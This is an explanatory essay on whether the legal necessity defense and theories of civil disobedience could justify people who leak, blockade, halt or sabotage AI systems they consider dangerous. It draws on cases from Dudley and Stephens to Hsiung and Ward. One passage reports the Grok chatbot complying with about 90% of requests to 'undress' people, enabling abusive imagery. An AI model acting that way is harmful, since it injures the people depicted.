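# Can legal necessity and civil disobedience justify unilateral action against dangerous AI?

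## The acts in question and two ways of justifying them

Some people who believe an artificial intelligence system is dangerous have broken the law or a promise of confidentiality to expose or obstruct it. Criminal law has a necessity defense for someone who commits an offense to prevent a greater harm, though courts apply it narrowly. Moral philosophy has its own literature on when a person may disobey. Both developed around other cases, such as segregated buses, the military draft and nuclear weapons, and people are only now trying to apply them to AI companies.

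Huamani (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives* that Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, because he was alarmed by what he had seen in three years there. Coxon also asked researchers still at the labs to think hard about what the next few years would be like for them (Fortune, 2026). Resigning is lawful and needs no defense. But a researcher who shares Coxon's fear might reasonably doubt that leaving is enough, since others can keep running the system. A citizen who doesn't work at a lab may have the same worry and even fewer ways to act on it.

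There are other lawful options. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is suing it for firing him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). On December 2, 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters (Pho, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026). The hard question is whether a worried person may do something that the law or a contract forbids once the lawful options run out.

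### Four acts

An insider can disclose confidential information. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI recently fired three employees, who say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. An outsider will struggle to judge a dispute like that, because an employee can warn people about a lab and mishandle its information in the same act.

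Blocking a building takes no inside access. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people rallied outside its San Francisco headquarters and police arrested about four of them, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that they were arrested for blocking the front doors to the lobby. The protesters blocked the doors in the middle of the day with reporters watching.

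The other two acts are more drastic. An engineer or operator with the right access could halt a running system without permission, and someone, insider or not, could destroy equipment that a system depends on.

| Act | Harm done | Can it be undone? | Openness | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosing confidential information | Breach of trust, loss to the company, and danger to others if the information is itself hazardous | No | Often secret at first; some disclosers come forward later | An insider |
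| Blocking a building | Some hours of lost work and access | Yes, the same day | Open | Anyone |
| Halting a running system from inside | Loss of service for the company and everyone relying on it | Usually, though harm during the outage remains | Either | An insider with access |
| Destroying equipment | Loss of property and service, and possible danger to people nearby | Only by replacing it | Usually secret | Insider or outsider |

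The acts don't fall into a single order from mild to severe. Disclosure involves no force but is irreversible. A shutdown sounds more aggressive, but a company can often restart the system within the day, and the damage depends almost entirely on who was relying on it. Blocking a door is the mildest act on nearly every count, but it is also the least likely to stop anything, because the company's models keep running during the blockade. This trade-off between how mild an act is and how much it could prevent is a problem for every theory of when to disobey.

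Openness matters because it is part of the most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience, which comes from John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* explains that Rawls defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. The lobby blockade fits this definition, but a secret leak or an act of sabotage does not. Some theorists call both of these uncivil disobedience, meaning principled lawbreaking that is covert or destructive, or that evades punishment. The label also covers animal rescue and riots, and theorists who use it say that each kind of act needs its own assessment.

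Scholars also disagree about which acts count as civil. Edward Snowden secretly copied and leaked classified documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, then put his name to the leak and defended it publicly. Some theorists therefore count it as civil. Many scholars treat any damage to property as violence, while others accept minor damage that sends a clear message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads.

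The actor's role is a further complication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rule departure, in which an official declines, for reasons of conscience, to carry out a duty of the office, and may serve the purpose of the office better by doing so. An engineer at a private lab isn't a public official, but a safety engineer who halts a system against a manager's orders can claim to have been doing their job, which an outsider can't.

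### Legal and moral justification

A justification is a reason why an otherwise wrongful act was right or permitted in the circumstances. Legal and moral judgments of the same act can differ widely, as they did in the case of Paul Grüninger.

Grüninger commanded the police in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. In August 1938 the federal authorities closed the border to refugees without visas from Austria, which Nazi Germany had just annexed. Grüninger kept letting them in, partly by recording false entry dates from before the closure. The cantonal government dismissed him in May 1939, and on December 23, 1940 the district court convicted him of breach of official duty and forgery and fined him 300 francs. These details come from *Paul Grüninger* (2022), a short history by the cantonal archive (Staatsarchiv St.Gallen), which puts the number of people he saved at several hundred. Newspapers in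 the 1990s gave figures of up to 3,000. Grüninger lost his pension, never found steady work again and died in 1972.

This is about as clear as moral cases get, yet his conviction stood for 55 years, until the same court acquitted him in 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Finally Clear Rescuer of WWII Jews* (1995) noted that the German government was still using the old argument against surviving deserters from Hitler's army, that what they did may have been morally right but broke the law.

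The acquittal complicates the example slightly. The court's president said that Grüninger had acted as an "emergency helper" when he falsified the papers, according to The Independent's *Rescuer cleared* (1995). That sounds like a legal ground closely related to necessity, rather than an apology. In *Rehabilitation of "offenders"*, the law professor Lukas Gschwend (2014) likewise separates the political rehabilitation that the cantonal government granted in 1993 from the legal one that followed. He thinks that a modern court can properly ask whether an earlier court correctly applied the law of its own day, and that doing so makes sense in Grüninger's case. So perhaps the law of 1940 could already have justified what Grüninger did, and the judges failed to see it. That is little comfort to a person deciding how to act, because Grüninger still had to live with the judgment he got.

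An act can also be legal but wrong, as turning the refugees back would have been. People who protest against AI companies often think the problem is similarly that the law allows what the companies are doing.

### Justification and excuse

Ferzan (2011), in *Justification and Excuse*, describes both justifications and excuses as reasons not to punish a defendant who has admitted to the offense or been found to have committed it. Most theorists of criminal law hold that a justified person did nothing morally wrong, while an excused person did wrong but is not to blame.

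The definition of justification matters when people act on mistaken beliefs. An engineer might halt a hospital's AI system because the logs suggest that it is about to recommend lethal doses, when in fact the logs are faulty and the system is fine. On an objective view, only the facts count, so the engineer has at best an excuse, because there was no danger. On a subjective view, the shutdown was justified if the engineer's reasons were good enough. If the engineer instead halts the system out of spite, and it happens to have been about to kill someone, the shutdown is justified on the objective view but not on the subjective one. On a dual view, which requires both real danger and the right reasons, neither shutdown is justified.

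Berman (2003), in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, argues that theorists have misdescribed this dispute. In Berman's account, a justified action is not a crime for the purposes of criminal law, whereas an excused defendant has committed a crime but is not punishable for it. Whether justification should depend on the facts or on the actor's beliefs is then a policy choice that analyzing the word "justified" cannot settle. A court could therefore accept a justification defense without declaring the act morally right.

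The choice of policy matters a good deal for AI. If someone halts a system and no disaster follows, it could be impossible to tell whether the fear was groundless or the shutdown worked. A court that insists on the facts will often be unable to get them.

The essay *Unjustified* argues that after decades of effort, no scholar is close to producing practical agreement on what justification and excuse mean or how to sort difficult cases, and that the distinction is not useful. That last claim may well be true in court, where a defendant who wins on either ground avoids punishment. Outside court the difference seems real, because an excuse covers one person on one occasion, whereas a justification is about the act and so bears on whether the next person in the same position may do it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee has proposed one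 defense of each kind for people who commit civil disobedience: an excuse based on deep and sincere conviction, and a necessity justification for reasonable responses to threats against basic needs.

### Why protest against AI is nearly always indirect

In direct disobedience, a person breaks the law they object to. Rosa Parks did this when she broke a segregation ordinance in Montgomery, Alabama, by refusing to give up her bus seat. In indirect disobedience, the protester breaks some other law. *Civil Disobedience* (Suber, 1999) gives the examples of trespass and traffic laws, which protesters may not object to.

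The charges that followed a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025 show that AI protest is indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break laws they do not themselves oppose. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused Wynd Kaufmyn, of the group Stop AI, of offenses including trespassing, unlawful assembly and obstructing business operations. Stop AI does not object to trespass law. It wants to end the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which no statute requires anyone to carry out or assist. KQED reported that some of the protesters outside Anthropic in November wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and build its own successor. Their complaint is that a law is missing, so there is no law they could disobey to protest directly.

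Most philosophers accept indirect disobedience for roughly this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of activists against police brutality, who can't protest by breaking a law that requires brutality because there isn't one. But indirect disobedience has disadvantages. Breaking the disputed law can create a constitutional test case in which a court rules on that law, whereas a trespass trial tests only the law of trespass. The message of an indirect protest is also less clear, since a passer-by who sees people sitting in a doorway needs to be told how the protest relates to AI. The AI protester who comes closest to direct disobedience is probably the insider who objects to a lab's secrecy and protests by disclosing its secrets.

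### Three kinds of danger

"Dangerous AI" can mean at least three things, and a theory that permits lawbreaking against one of them may forbid it against another.

A system may be doing harm now. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) summarizes a case from February 2026 in which more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI disclosed internal documents about the chatbot Grok. Safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could enable child sexual abuse material, and Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" people. Nobody needs to forecast this kind of harm, because it already has victims, and switching off the feature would prevent more.

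A company may also be hiding a defect. The best-known example comes from social media, where Frances Haugen disclosed documents showing that Facebook knew its products caused harm and concealed it, as AIWI recounts. An AI company that hid a failed safety test would be in a similar position. Secrecy is a large part of the wrong in such cases, and disclosure addresses it directly. Destroying equipment would do little for people who still didn't know what the company knew.

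The third is a feared future catastrophe, such as the loss of human control over very capable systems. The stakes are far larger than in the other two cases, and the evidence is far more open to dispute. The general fear is already public. Pho noted that Anthropic warned of catastrophic risk from advanced AI while preparing to list on the stock market, and Kaufmyn cited remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the worst case is "lights out for all of us." Those who hold this fear disagree with others mainly about how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it might come. A leak might still show that a particular model is worse than the company admits, but disclosure can achieve less here than it could if the danger were secret. The case for unilateral action therefore depends more on acts that try to stop the work itself, which are the hardest to defend.

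### The positions and where they part

Courts mostly hold the necessity defense to strict conditions, but some lawyers and scholars argue that climate protesters should at least be allowed to present it to a jury, and AI protesters could borrow that argument. Defenders of civil disobedience support open, non-violent lawbreaking. A more radical position defends even sabotage, on the lesser-evil ground that harming someone is permissible when it prevents a much greater harm. All of these positions face a worry about unilateral action, which means acting on one's own judgment without authority from those entitled to decide. When many people can each take a step alone, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. Whistleblowing, in which an insider discloses serious wrongdoing or danger to people who can act on it, has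 its own theories and legal protections. The positions divide mostly over whether the danger is imminent, meaning about to happen with no time for other means; whether one person's act would prevent it; and whether any lawful alternative remains. Grüninger could answer all three questions fairly easily, because the refugees were at the border, a false date let them stay, and his lawful orders were to send them back. A protester in the doorway of an AI company would find each question much harder to answer.

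## Why courts keep the necessity defense narrow

Lawyers usually begin the history of the necessity defense with an English murder case, *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). The yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic that July, and its crew of four escaped in a small open boat with two tins of turnips and no fresh water. On about the twentieth day the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was 17 and very ill. The mate, Edwin Stephens, had agreed to the killing, but the fourth man had not. All three survivors ate from the body, and a passing ship rescued them four days later.

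The jury found that the men would probably have died before the rescue if they hadn't eaten Parker, and left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder. The judges held that it was. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked who would judge this sort of necessity and how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives. He noted that the men had chosen the weakest and youngest person in the boat, and feared that later killers would use necessity as a legal excuse. The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

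Few defendants will have a stronger claim of necessity than Dudley and Stephens. They were close to death, they could not call for help, and the killing probably kept three people alive. The judgment covers only the killing of an innocent person, and later courts have accepted necessity for lesser offenses. But Lord Coleridge's question about who should judge necessity applies equally to trespass, because a trespasser who pleads necessity has also decided alone that one harm outweighs another.

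### What a defendant must show

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt, is fairly generous. Its section 3.02 justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm or evil, on three conditions:

- The harm avoided is greater than the harm that the broken law exists to prevent.
- No other provision of law deals with the specific situation.
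- No legislative purpose to exclude the justification plainly appears.

Section 3.02 has no separate imminence requirement, so a defendant can argue that acting early was necessary. But a defendant who was reckless or negligent in causing the danger, or in judging what it called for, loses the defense against charges that require only recklessness or negligence.

California's courts developed the defense without a statute, and they are stricter. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), has six elements. The defendant must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone, and must have had no adequate legal alternative. The act must not have created a greater danger than the one it avoided, which would be a serious problem for someone who shut down an AI system that a hospital relied on. The defendant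 must have actually believed that the act was necessary, and that belief must have been reasonable. The defendant also must not have substantially contributed to the emergency, which could be a problem for an engineer who helped build the system.

These conditions are strict, but some defendants can meet them. The instruction's notes cite the case of a homeless man charged with sleeping in a park. An appeals court held in 1998 that he was entitled to have a jury consider necessity, because lack of sleep is arguably a significant evil and he couldn't afford to sleep anywhere else.

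Federal courts have their own version of the defense. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court region that covers California and eight other western states, the current model jury instruction, *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, adds an explicit requirement that the defendant reasonably expected the act to prevent the harm. Necessity is an excuse in the instruction's title, and judges in the same circuit have also described it as justifying the crime, but the verdict is the same under either label.

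| Question | Model Penal Code | Judicial Council of California | Ninth Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How do the harms compare? | Harm avoided is greater | Act creates no greater danger | Defendant chose the lesser evil |
| How soon must the harm be? | No separate requirement | Emergency | Imminent |
| Must the act work? | Only as part of being "necessary" | Only as part of being "necessary" | Defendant reasonably expected it to |
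| Were there lawful options? | Only as part of being "necessary" | No adequate one | No reasonable one |
| Must the belief be reasonable? | Not always, but carelessness limits the defense | Yes | Yes |
| Who has to prove what? | Prosecution must disprove the defense once there is some evidence for it | Defendant must prove it more likely than not | Defendant must prove it more likely than not |

The burden of proof could decide an AI case. Suppose the jurors hear the expert witnesses and find it equally likely that a system did or didn't pose an imminent danger. Under the Model Penal Code's rule, the prosecution has failed to disprove the defense, and the jury should acquit. In California or a federal court in the Ninth Circuit, the defense fails because the defendant hasn't shown that an imminent danger was more likely than not.

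### Why the Ninth Circuit excluded indirect protest

On December 4, 1989, thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American involvement in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed simulated blood on the counters, walls and carpet, and ignored a federal officer's orders to disperse. Three of them, including Gregory Schoon, argued at trial that they had acted to prevent further bloodshed in El Salvador. The judge, who sat without a jury, accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but refused to consider the necessity defense because the harm wasn't immediate, the protest wouldn't stop it, and the protesters had legal alternatives.

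In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit could have upheld the convictions on those grounds, but it went further and held that necessity is never a defense for indirect civil disobedience.

Under the court's test, a defendant had to choose the lesser evil, act to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expect the act to prevent that harm directly, and have no legal alternative. The judges thought that an indirect protest must always fail on the elements other than imminence. They did not rely on imminence because they thought such a protest could sometimes concern an imminent harm.

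The protesters wanted to change a policy. In assessing the balance of harms, the court held that the mere existence of a lawful policy is not a harm that a court can recognize. It also found the deaths that might result from the policy too general to count. The judges reasoned that the law could not function if courts let people act on their own view of which lawful policies are harmful.

On causation, the judges contrasted the protest with traditional necessity cases, in which the act itself prevents the harm. A prisoner escapes death by fleeing a burning jail, and someone stops a fire by demolishing a house to make a firebreak. Blocking a tax office could save people in El Salvador only if Congress then changed its mind, a decision the protesters don't control.

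Their claim that they had no legal alternative failed for the same reason. Because Congress could always change the policy, petitioning Congress was always an alternative, however unlikely it was to succeed.

The Schoon opinion gives the example of a city council that orders workers to put a suspected carcinogen into the drinking water at once. Physically blocking the delivery would be direct disobedience, because the blockade itself would prevent a specific harm. An engineer who halted a dangerous AI system would look more like the people blocking the delivery than like the defendants in Schoon. The protesters who blocked Anthropic's front doors are closer to those defendants, since any lasting effect depended on somebody else's decision. However, the Schoon court was concerned with policies that Congress had adopted, not a private company's decision to train a model. The ruling also doesn't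 bind California's state courts, which handle ordinary trespass charges.

The court's theory and its rule don't fit together well. The judges called necessity "essentially, a utilitarian defense", one that permits a crime when it does society more good than harm. But a utilitarian would consider small chances of preventing very large harms, and obstructing an office for an hour does little harm. The theory supports a total ban only if protests of this kind do no good on balance, or if letting courts consider them one by one would do more harm than good. The court gave some reasons to believe the second. It said that case-by-case hearings waste trial judges' time and draw them into questions that belong to Congress and the president, and that the faint prospect of a defense misleads protesters about the risk they are taking. Judge Ferdinand Fernandez agreed with the result but doubted that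 the defense should rest on utilitarian theory alone. He also thought that circuit precedent prevented the court from ruling out the defense completely in such cases.

### Choices already made, and private force

The argument from democracy is stronger where a legislature has weighed the harms. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative formed to supply marijuana to qualified patients after California legalized medical use in 1996. The federal government sued in 1998 under the Controlled Substances Act, and a judge ordered the cooperative to stop. When it continued, the judge found it in contempt and rejected its argument that the patients' medical needs made the sales necessary. An appeals court then held that medical necessity was a valid defense.

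The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a medical necessity defense for distributing marijuana in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001). Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that Congress had classified marijuana as a drug with no accepted medical use and had made an exception only for government-approved research. Congress had therefore already compared the harms, and a court could not use necessity to compare them again. Thomas also called it an open question whether federal courts may recognize any necessity defense that Congress has not written into a statute. Three justices agreed with the result but objected to that statement.

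This is a good reason for restraint when Congress has decided the question that a defendant wants a jury to reconsider, but a weaker one when lawmakers have never addressed the danger. Legislators who haven't acted may have considered a risk and accepted it, or they may not have dealt with it yet, and the Model Penal Code excludes the defense only if a purpose to exclude it plainly appears. That helps AI protesters, who complain that a law is missing. A judge could reply that in a democracy leaving an activity lawful is also a choice, but that would stretch the argument in *Oakland Cannabis* considerably.

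Neither American case fully covers a defendant who directly disables the thing that would do the harm. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with such defendants in *R v Jones* (2006). Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, protesters entered the air base at Fairford in England, from which American bombers were due to fly, and some damaged fuel tankers and bomb trailers. They relied on a statute that allows reasonable force to prevent a crime, and argued that the invasion was the crime of aggression. The judges accepted that aggression is a crime in international law, but held that the statute did not apply because Parliament had never made it a crime in English law.

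Lord Hoffmann made the broader argument that a court must judge whether force was reasonable in the context of a working state, where people can take legal disputes to the courts and political ones to the voters. He reasoned that someone who fears that others are about to act unlawfully should therefore go to the authorities. If they refuse to act, the person can ask a court to order them to, and if that fails, can campaign for a change of policy. He allowed for emergencies, such as defending oneself against an attacker when no police officer is nearby, but he thought that a claim like the Fairford protesters' should not go to a jury.

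This is the best answer in these cases to Lord Coleridge's question. A state can't leave it to each citizen to decide when force is right, because people who disagree about the war, or about AI, would then be entitled to use force against each other's projects. But the argument assumes that people can take their objections to court, and English judges are very reluctant to review a decision to go to war. The Fairford protesters could expect little help from the courts and had only a few days to act through democratic politics.

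### The rescue of hens and ducks in Sonoma County

California's most recent major ruling on these questions is *The People v. Wayne Hansen Hsiung*, a case concerning poultry, which the state Court of Appeal issued on April 30, 2026. Hsiung, a former corporate lawyer, cofounded the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere. Its members carry out what they call open rescues, in which they enter farms without permission, film the conditions and sometimes take away animals they think need a vet.

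Hsiung and his colleagues began investigating Sunrise Farms, an egg producer with about 800,000 hens, in July 2016. He entered several times through unlocked doors and filmed birds that appeared to be sick, injured or unable to move. A veterinarian who watched the footage told him it showed severe overcrowding, and some birds were too ill or badly hurt to reach food and water easily. The group took its concerns to the district attorney and the sheriff, who did nothing. Hadar Aviram, a criminal law professor, gave him a written opinion that someone who removed sick animals should be able to plead necessity. Hsiung was carrying that opinion on May 29, 2018, when he and several hundred activists went onto the farm, ignored the owners' demands to leave, and took several chickens.

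In June 2019 activists entered a second farm, Reichardt Duck Farm, and some locked themselves by the neck to the processing line. Hsiung disagreed with that tactic and took no part in it. But he had given the activists legal advice, and he led a vigil at the farm later that day. Bonnie Klapper, a former federal prosecutor, had told him beforehand that necessity would justify entering to help the ducks.

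The trial judge ruled that the necessity defense covers only harm to humans, and that in any case a planned action could not be a response to an immediate danger. In November 2023 the jury convicted Hsiung of one count of conspiracy and two of trespass, but could not agree on another conspiracy count.

The appeals judges left open whether animal suffering can ever support the defense. They accepted that cruelty to animals is against public policy in California, but said this doesn't entitle people to enter a regulated commercial farm and deal with it themselves. Legislative choices mattered here too. In an earlier case, a woman who kept dozens of cats to save them from being put down could not plead necessity, because state law expressly allows shelters to put cats down.

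Hsiung lost mainly because the judges saw no emergency. They quoted a dictionary that defines an emergency as an unforeseen combination of circumstances calling for immediate action, and they found nothing unforeseen. Hsiung had said that "these were not hasty decisions". His group had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian and trained volunteers, and both actions took place during or just before an annual animal rights conference in the area.

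A conference date is good evidence that the activists chose the day for their own reasons. But the rest of the planning shouldn't count so heavily against them. A defendant must reasonably believe that the act is necessary, and people form reasonable beliefs by gathering evidence and asking experts. If a court treats that work as proof that there was no emergency, a careful person is worse off than an impulsive one. The court also cited with approval the case of the homeless man in the park, who presumably knew in advance that he would have nowhere to sleep. Foresight doesn't rule out imminence, since a person can see a danger coming for months and still have to act at the last moment. Someone who studied an AI system for a year before halting it would risk having that study count against them.

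The judges also questioned Hsiung's claim that he had no lawful option left. Under section 599a of California's Penal Code, anyone can swear a complaint before a magistrate that animal cruelty is taking place at a particular site, and the magistrate must then immediately issue a warrant for officers to search it. Hsiung had made many reports to the authorities, but there was no evidence that he had ever sworn such a complaint.

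This objection seems the sounder of the two, because asking officials to use their discretion is different from using a procedure that obliges them to act. The judges discussed a 1974 case in which a prisoner who had escaped to avoid a sexual assault could rely on necessity if a history of futile complaints had made further complaints pointless. Hsiung could show a history of futile reports, but he couldn't show that the one procedure designed for his situation had failed.

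### What the jury does not hear

A judge can reject the necessity defense before trial. Usually the prosecutor asks for a ruling that the defense is unavailable, and the defendant responds with an offer of proof, a description of the evidence they would present. The judge assumes this evidence is true and decides whether a reasonable jury could find every element of the defense proved. If any element fails, the jury receives no instruction on necessity, and the judge can exclude the supporting evidence as irrelevant.

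Keeping the defense narrow can drastically limit what jurors hear. Hsiung's trial judge barred all evidence about necessity and ordered every reference to it removed from the two legal opinions, although she accepted that the "vast majority" of their content was about necessity. She let him rely only on a statute that allows people to enter property to feed or water an impounded animal that has gone without for more than 12 hours. The prosecutor then had a farm owner testify that he had never seen the activists give the animals food or water. The jurors therefore heard that Hsiung had failed to do what the statute allows, but not that two lawyers had told him he could do more. They sent the judge several questions about what kind of legal mistake they could consider.

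Critics say that judges who bar the defense are deciding questions of fact that belong to the jury. Lambek (1987), in *Necessity and International Law*, argued that courts deny peace activists a constitutional right when they bar the defense and exclude the activists' evidence and witnesses. The judges in *Schoon* acknowledged a related criticism, that courts had quietly raised the normally low threshold for putting a defense before a jury in order to keep necessity out. They responded by openly adopting a rule that excludes the defense in cases of indirect protest.

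The usual reply is that a judge who assumes the defendant's evidence is true hasn't decided any facts. That works for questions of law, such as whether the defense protects animals as well as people, or whether Congress has ruled out medical marijuana. It works less well for elements that are matters of degree. Whether a lawful alternative was adequate depends on what would have happened if the defendant had tried it, which is a question of fact that witnesses could testify about. The rule in *Schoon* that petitioning Congress is always a reasonable alternative, whatever its chance of success, avoids this question by giving the same answer in every case, even though that answer will sometimes be false.

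Another concern is whether juries can judge these claims well, since jurors with no special training would have to assess a forecast about El Salvador or about AI systems that don't exist yet. Two juries might reach opposite verdicts on the same act, and neither would give reasons. Jurors might also acquit because they like the defendant's cause, without checking whether the defense's elements are met. These are real problems, but judges have no more expertise in AI forecasting than jurors do. Juries also already decide whether a frightened person's use of force was reasonable, and they hear conflicting experts in medical and engineering cases.

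A jury decides after the event whether the act was necessary, which partly answers Lord Coleridge's worry about defendants judging their own necessity. When the defense is available at trial, the defendant's opinion is only a claim that others test and can reject. But the harm may already have happened by then, and the prospect of an acquittal could encourage more people to act. These concerns are serious when the act is destroying equipment, but they seem a fairly weak reason to keep the evidence from jurors altogether when the act is a few hours of trespass.

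The California judges in Hsiung's case quoted a 1985 opinion about a protest at a nuclear missile plant. The judge who wrote it mentioned the Underground Railroad and the civil rights marches, and thought that people can call such acts necessary only in hindsight and that those who defy the law must accept the consequences in the meantime. The judges in Hsiung's case therefore didn't claim that every unlawful protest in history had been wrong. In a footnote, they also declined to follow a more permissive 2021 decision by Washington State's highest court in a climate protest case.

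### An honest mistake about necessity

Hsiung lost on necessity, but the judges held that he should have been allowed to tell the jury he honestly believed necessity made his actions lawful, even though that belief was mistaken.

The ruling depends on the distinction between general-intent and specific-intent crimes. For a general-intent crime, such as refusing to leave private property, the prosecution has to prove only that the defendant meant to do the act, and a mistake about the law is no defense. For a specific-intent crime, such as conspiracy or trespass with intent to interfere with a lawful business, the prosecution also has to prove a further purpose, so an honest mistake about the law is a defense if it shows that the defendant lacked that purpose.

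The judges relied on a 2005 case about a man who sold marijuana believing that California's medical marijuana law allowed it. His mistake was no defense to the sales, but it was a defense to conspiracy, which in California requires an intention to break the law. The state's lawyers argued that Hsiung's two claims were incompatible, since a person can't believe both that an act is lawful and that there is no choice but to break the law. The judges called this logic flawed because Hsiung knew that trespass is normally a crime but thought the law made an exception for cases like his. The judges reversed his convictions for conspiracy and for trespass with intent to interfere with a business, and upheld the one for refusing to leave.

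The legal opinions were evidence of planning, so they helped to show that there was no emergency, which defeated the necessity defense. But they were also the best evidence that Hsiung had acted in good faith.

*Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) quotes a filing in which the California attorney general's office attacked the decision, warning that "a belief in necessity is now a defense" and that defendants could now rely on their own moral code. That overstates the ruling, which concerned a good-faith belief that the act was lawful. An activist who knowingly breaks a law they think is wrong doesn't have that belief. But the filing does expose a weak point in the ruling. A person can intend to interfere with a farm's business while honestly believing that the law permits it, so it isn't obvious how the mistake removes the intent that this kind of trespass requires, though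 the reasoning fits conspiracy much better.

The judges did not decide whether Hsiung had acted in good faith. In *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, a law firm's commentary for farm owners, Simpson predicted that an opinion written by a sympathetic lawyer to reach a desired result would probably undermine a claim of good faith. The next activist who plans a similar rescue will also have more trouble claiming good faith than Hsiung did, because a published decision now holds that necessity doesn't cover it.

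Both sides asked the Supreme Court of California to intervene. The court's *Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026* (2026) records that it declined to review the case or depublish the opinion. Depublication would have removed the opinion's force as precedent. Trial judges in San Francisco, where protesters have blockaded both OpenAI and Anthropic, must therefore follow the opinion unless another appeals court disagrees. A month later, Hsiung's supporters announced in the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project's *State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal* (2026) that the remaining case against him had ended. By then he had served about half of a 90-day sentence.

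The conviction for refusing to leave still stands. That offense carries up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $1,000, and a mistaken belief in necessity is no defense to it. A prosecutor who wants to keep a protester's reasons from the jury can charge that offense alone.

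## The case for letting climate protesters argue necessity

Climate protesters have brought much of the recent litigation over the necessity defense, and protesters against AI would face similar problems. The harm climate protesters fear is enormous but mostly in the future, the activity that causes it is legal, and one person can interrupt only a tiny part of that activity. Their lawyers usually ask only that jurors hear the evidence and decide whether the protest was necessary. A judge can allow this without believing that the protest was necessary.

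William Quigley, a law professor in New Orleans, argued in a 2003 article that juries should decide necessity claims, and he later worked on a law professors' brief in a Minnesota pipeline case. Lance Long and Ted Hamilton made the argument for climate protest in *The Climate Necessity Defense* (2018). Like other critics, they object that excluding the defense before trial takes questions of fact, such as how urgent the danger is, away from the jury.

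### Kenneth Ward's closing window

Kenneth Ward, who had worked on environmental problems for more than 40 years, made one of the fullest versions of the argument to reach an appeals court. On October 11, 2016, he entered a pipeline facility in Washington State without permission and stopped the flow of Canadian tar sands oil to nearby refineries. Other activists did the same in three more states. Ward admitted what he had done and offered eight expert witnesses to show that it was necessary, but the trial judge excluded all evidence of necessity. The first jury couldn't agree on a verdict. A second convicted him of burglary but couldn't agree on a charge of sabotage.

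Ward argued that the window for action on climate change had narrowed so far that only immediate, emergency action would do. This makes imminence depend on when the last chance to prevent the harm passes, rather than on when the harm arrives. The two usually coincide, but not always. Suppose a child swallows a poison that kills after a week, and the antidote works only within the first hour. Breaking into a closed pharmacy is necessary during that hour, even though the death is a week away. Courts require imminence largely because a distant harm normally leaves time to get help lawfully, but the child doesn't have that time. Climate change is similar in one respect, since much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries and is very hard to remove.

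The argument that the window for action is closing is hard to apply to climate change, which has no final deadline. Each extra tonne of emissions makes things slightly worse, this year and next year, so if the argument justifies breaking the law on one day, it justifies it on every other day too, which looks more like a standing permission than an emergency.

A better version of Ward's argument is his statement that the shutdown "certainly minimized the harm flowing from that quantum's contribution", meaning the oil that didn't flow while the pipeline was closed. There is a deadline for stopping a particular load of oil, because it has to be stopped before somebody burns it. But the harm from that load is minute, and the company could presumably send the oil later. Ward's defense needs a harm that is large enough to outweigh a burglary and that he could directly reduce. Global warming is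 easily large enough, but he could hardly affect it. He could reduce the harm from one day's oil, though that harm may not outweigh the burglary.

Some defendants now say that the harm has already begun. Extinction Rebellion UK, in *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in "Victory for common sense"* (2026), pointed out that one of its protests took place in July 2022, on the first day that temperatures in Britain passed 40°C. It put heat deaths at around 2,900 that year and more than 5,200 in 2026. Deaths like these make it much harder to call the danger remote. They don't help defendants prove causation, because no protest today can undo the emissions behind today's heat.

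### The Washington rulings

In *State Of Washington v. Kenneth A. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed Ward's conviction because excluding his evidence had violated his constitutional right to present a defense. The judges assumed that his evidence was true, as the law required at that stage, and concluded that a rational juror could accept it, without deciding whether he had acted out of necessity.

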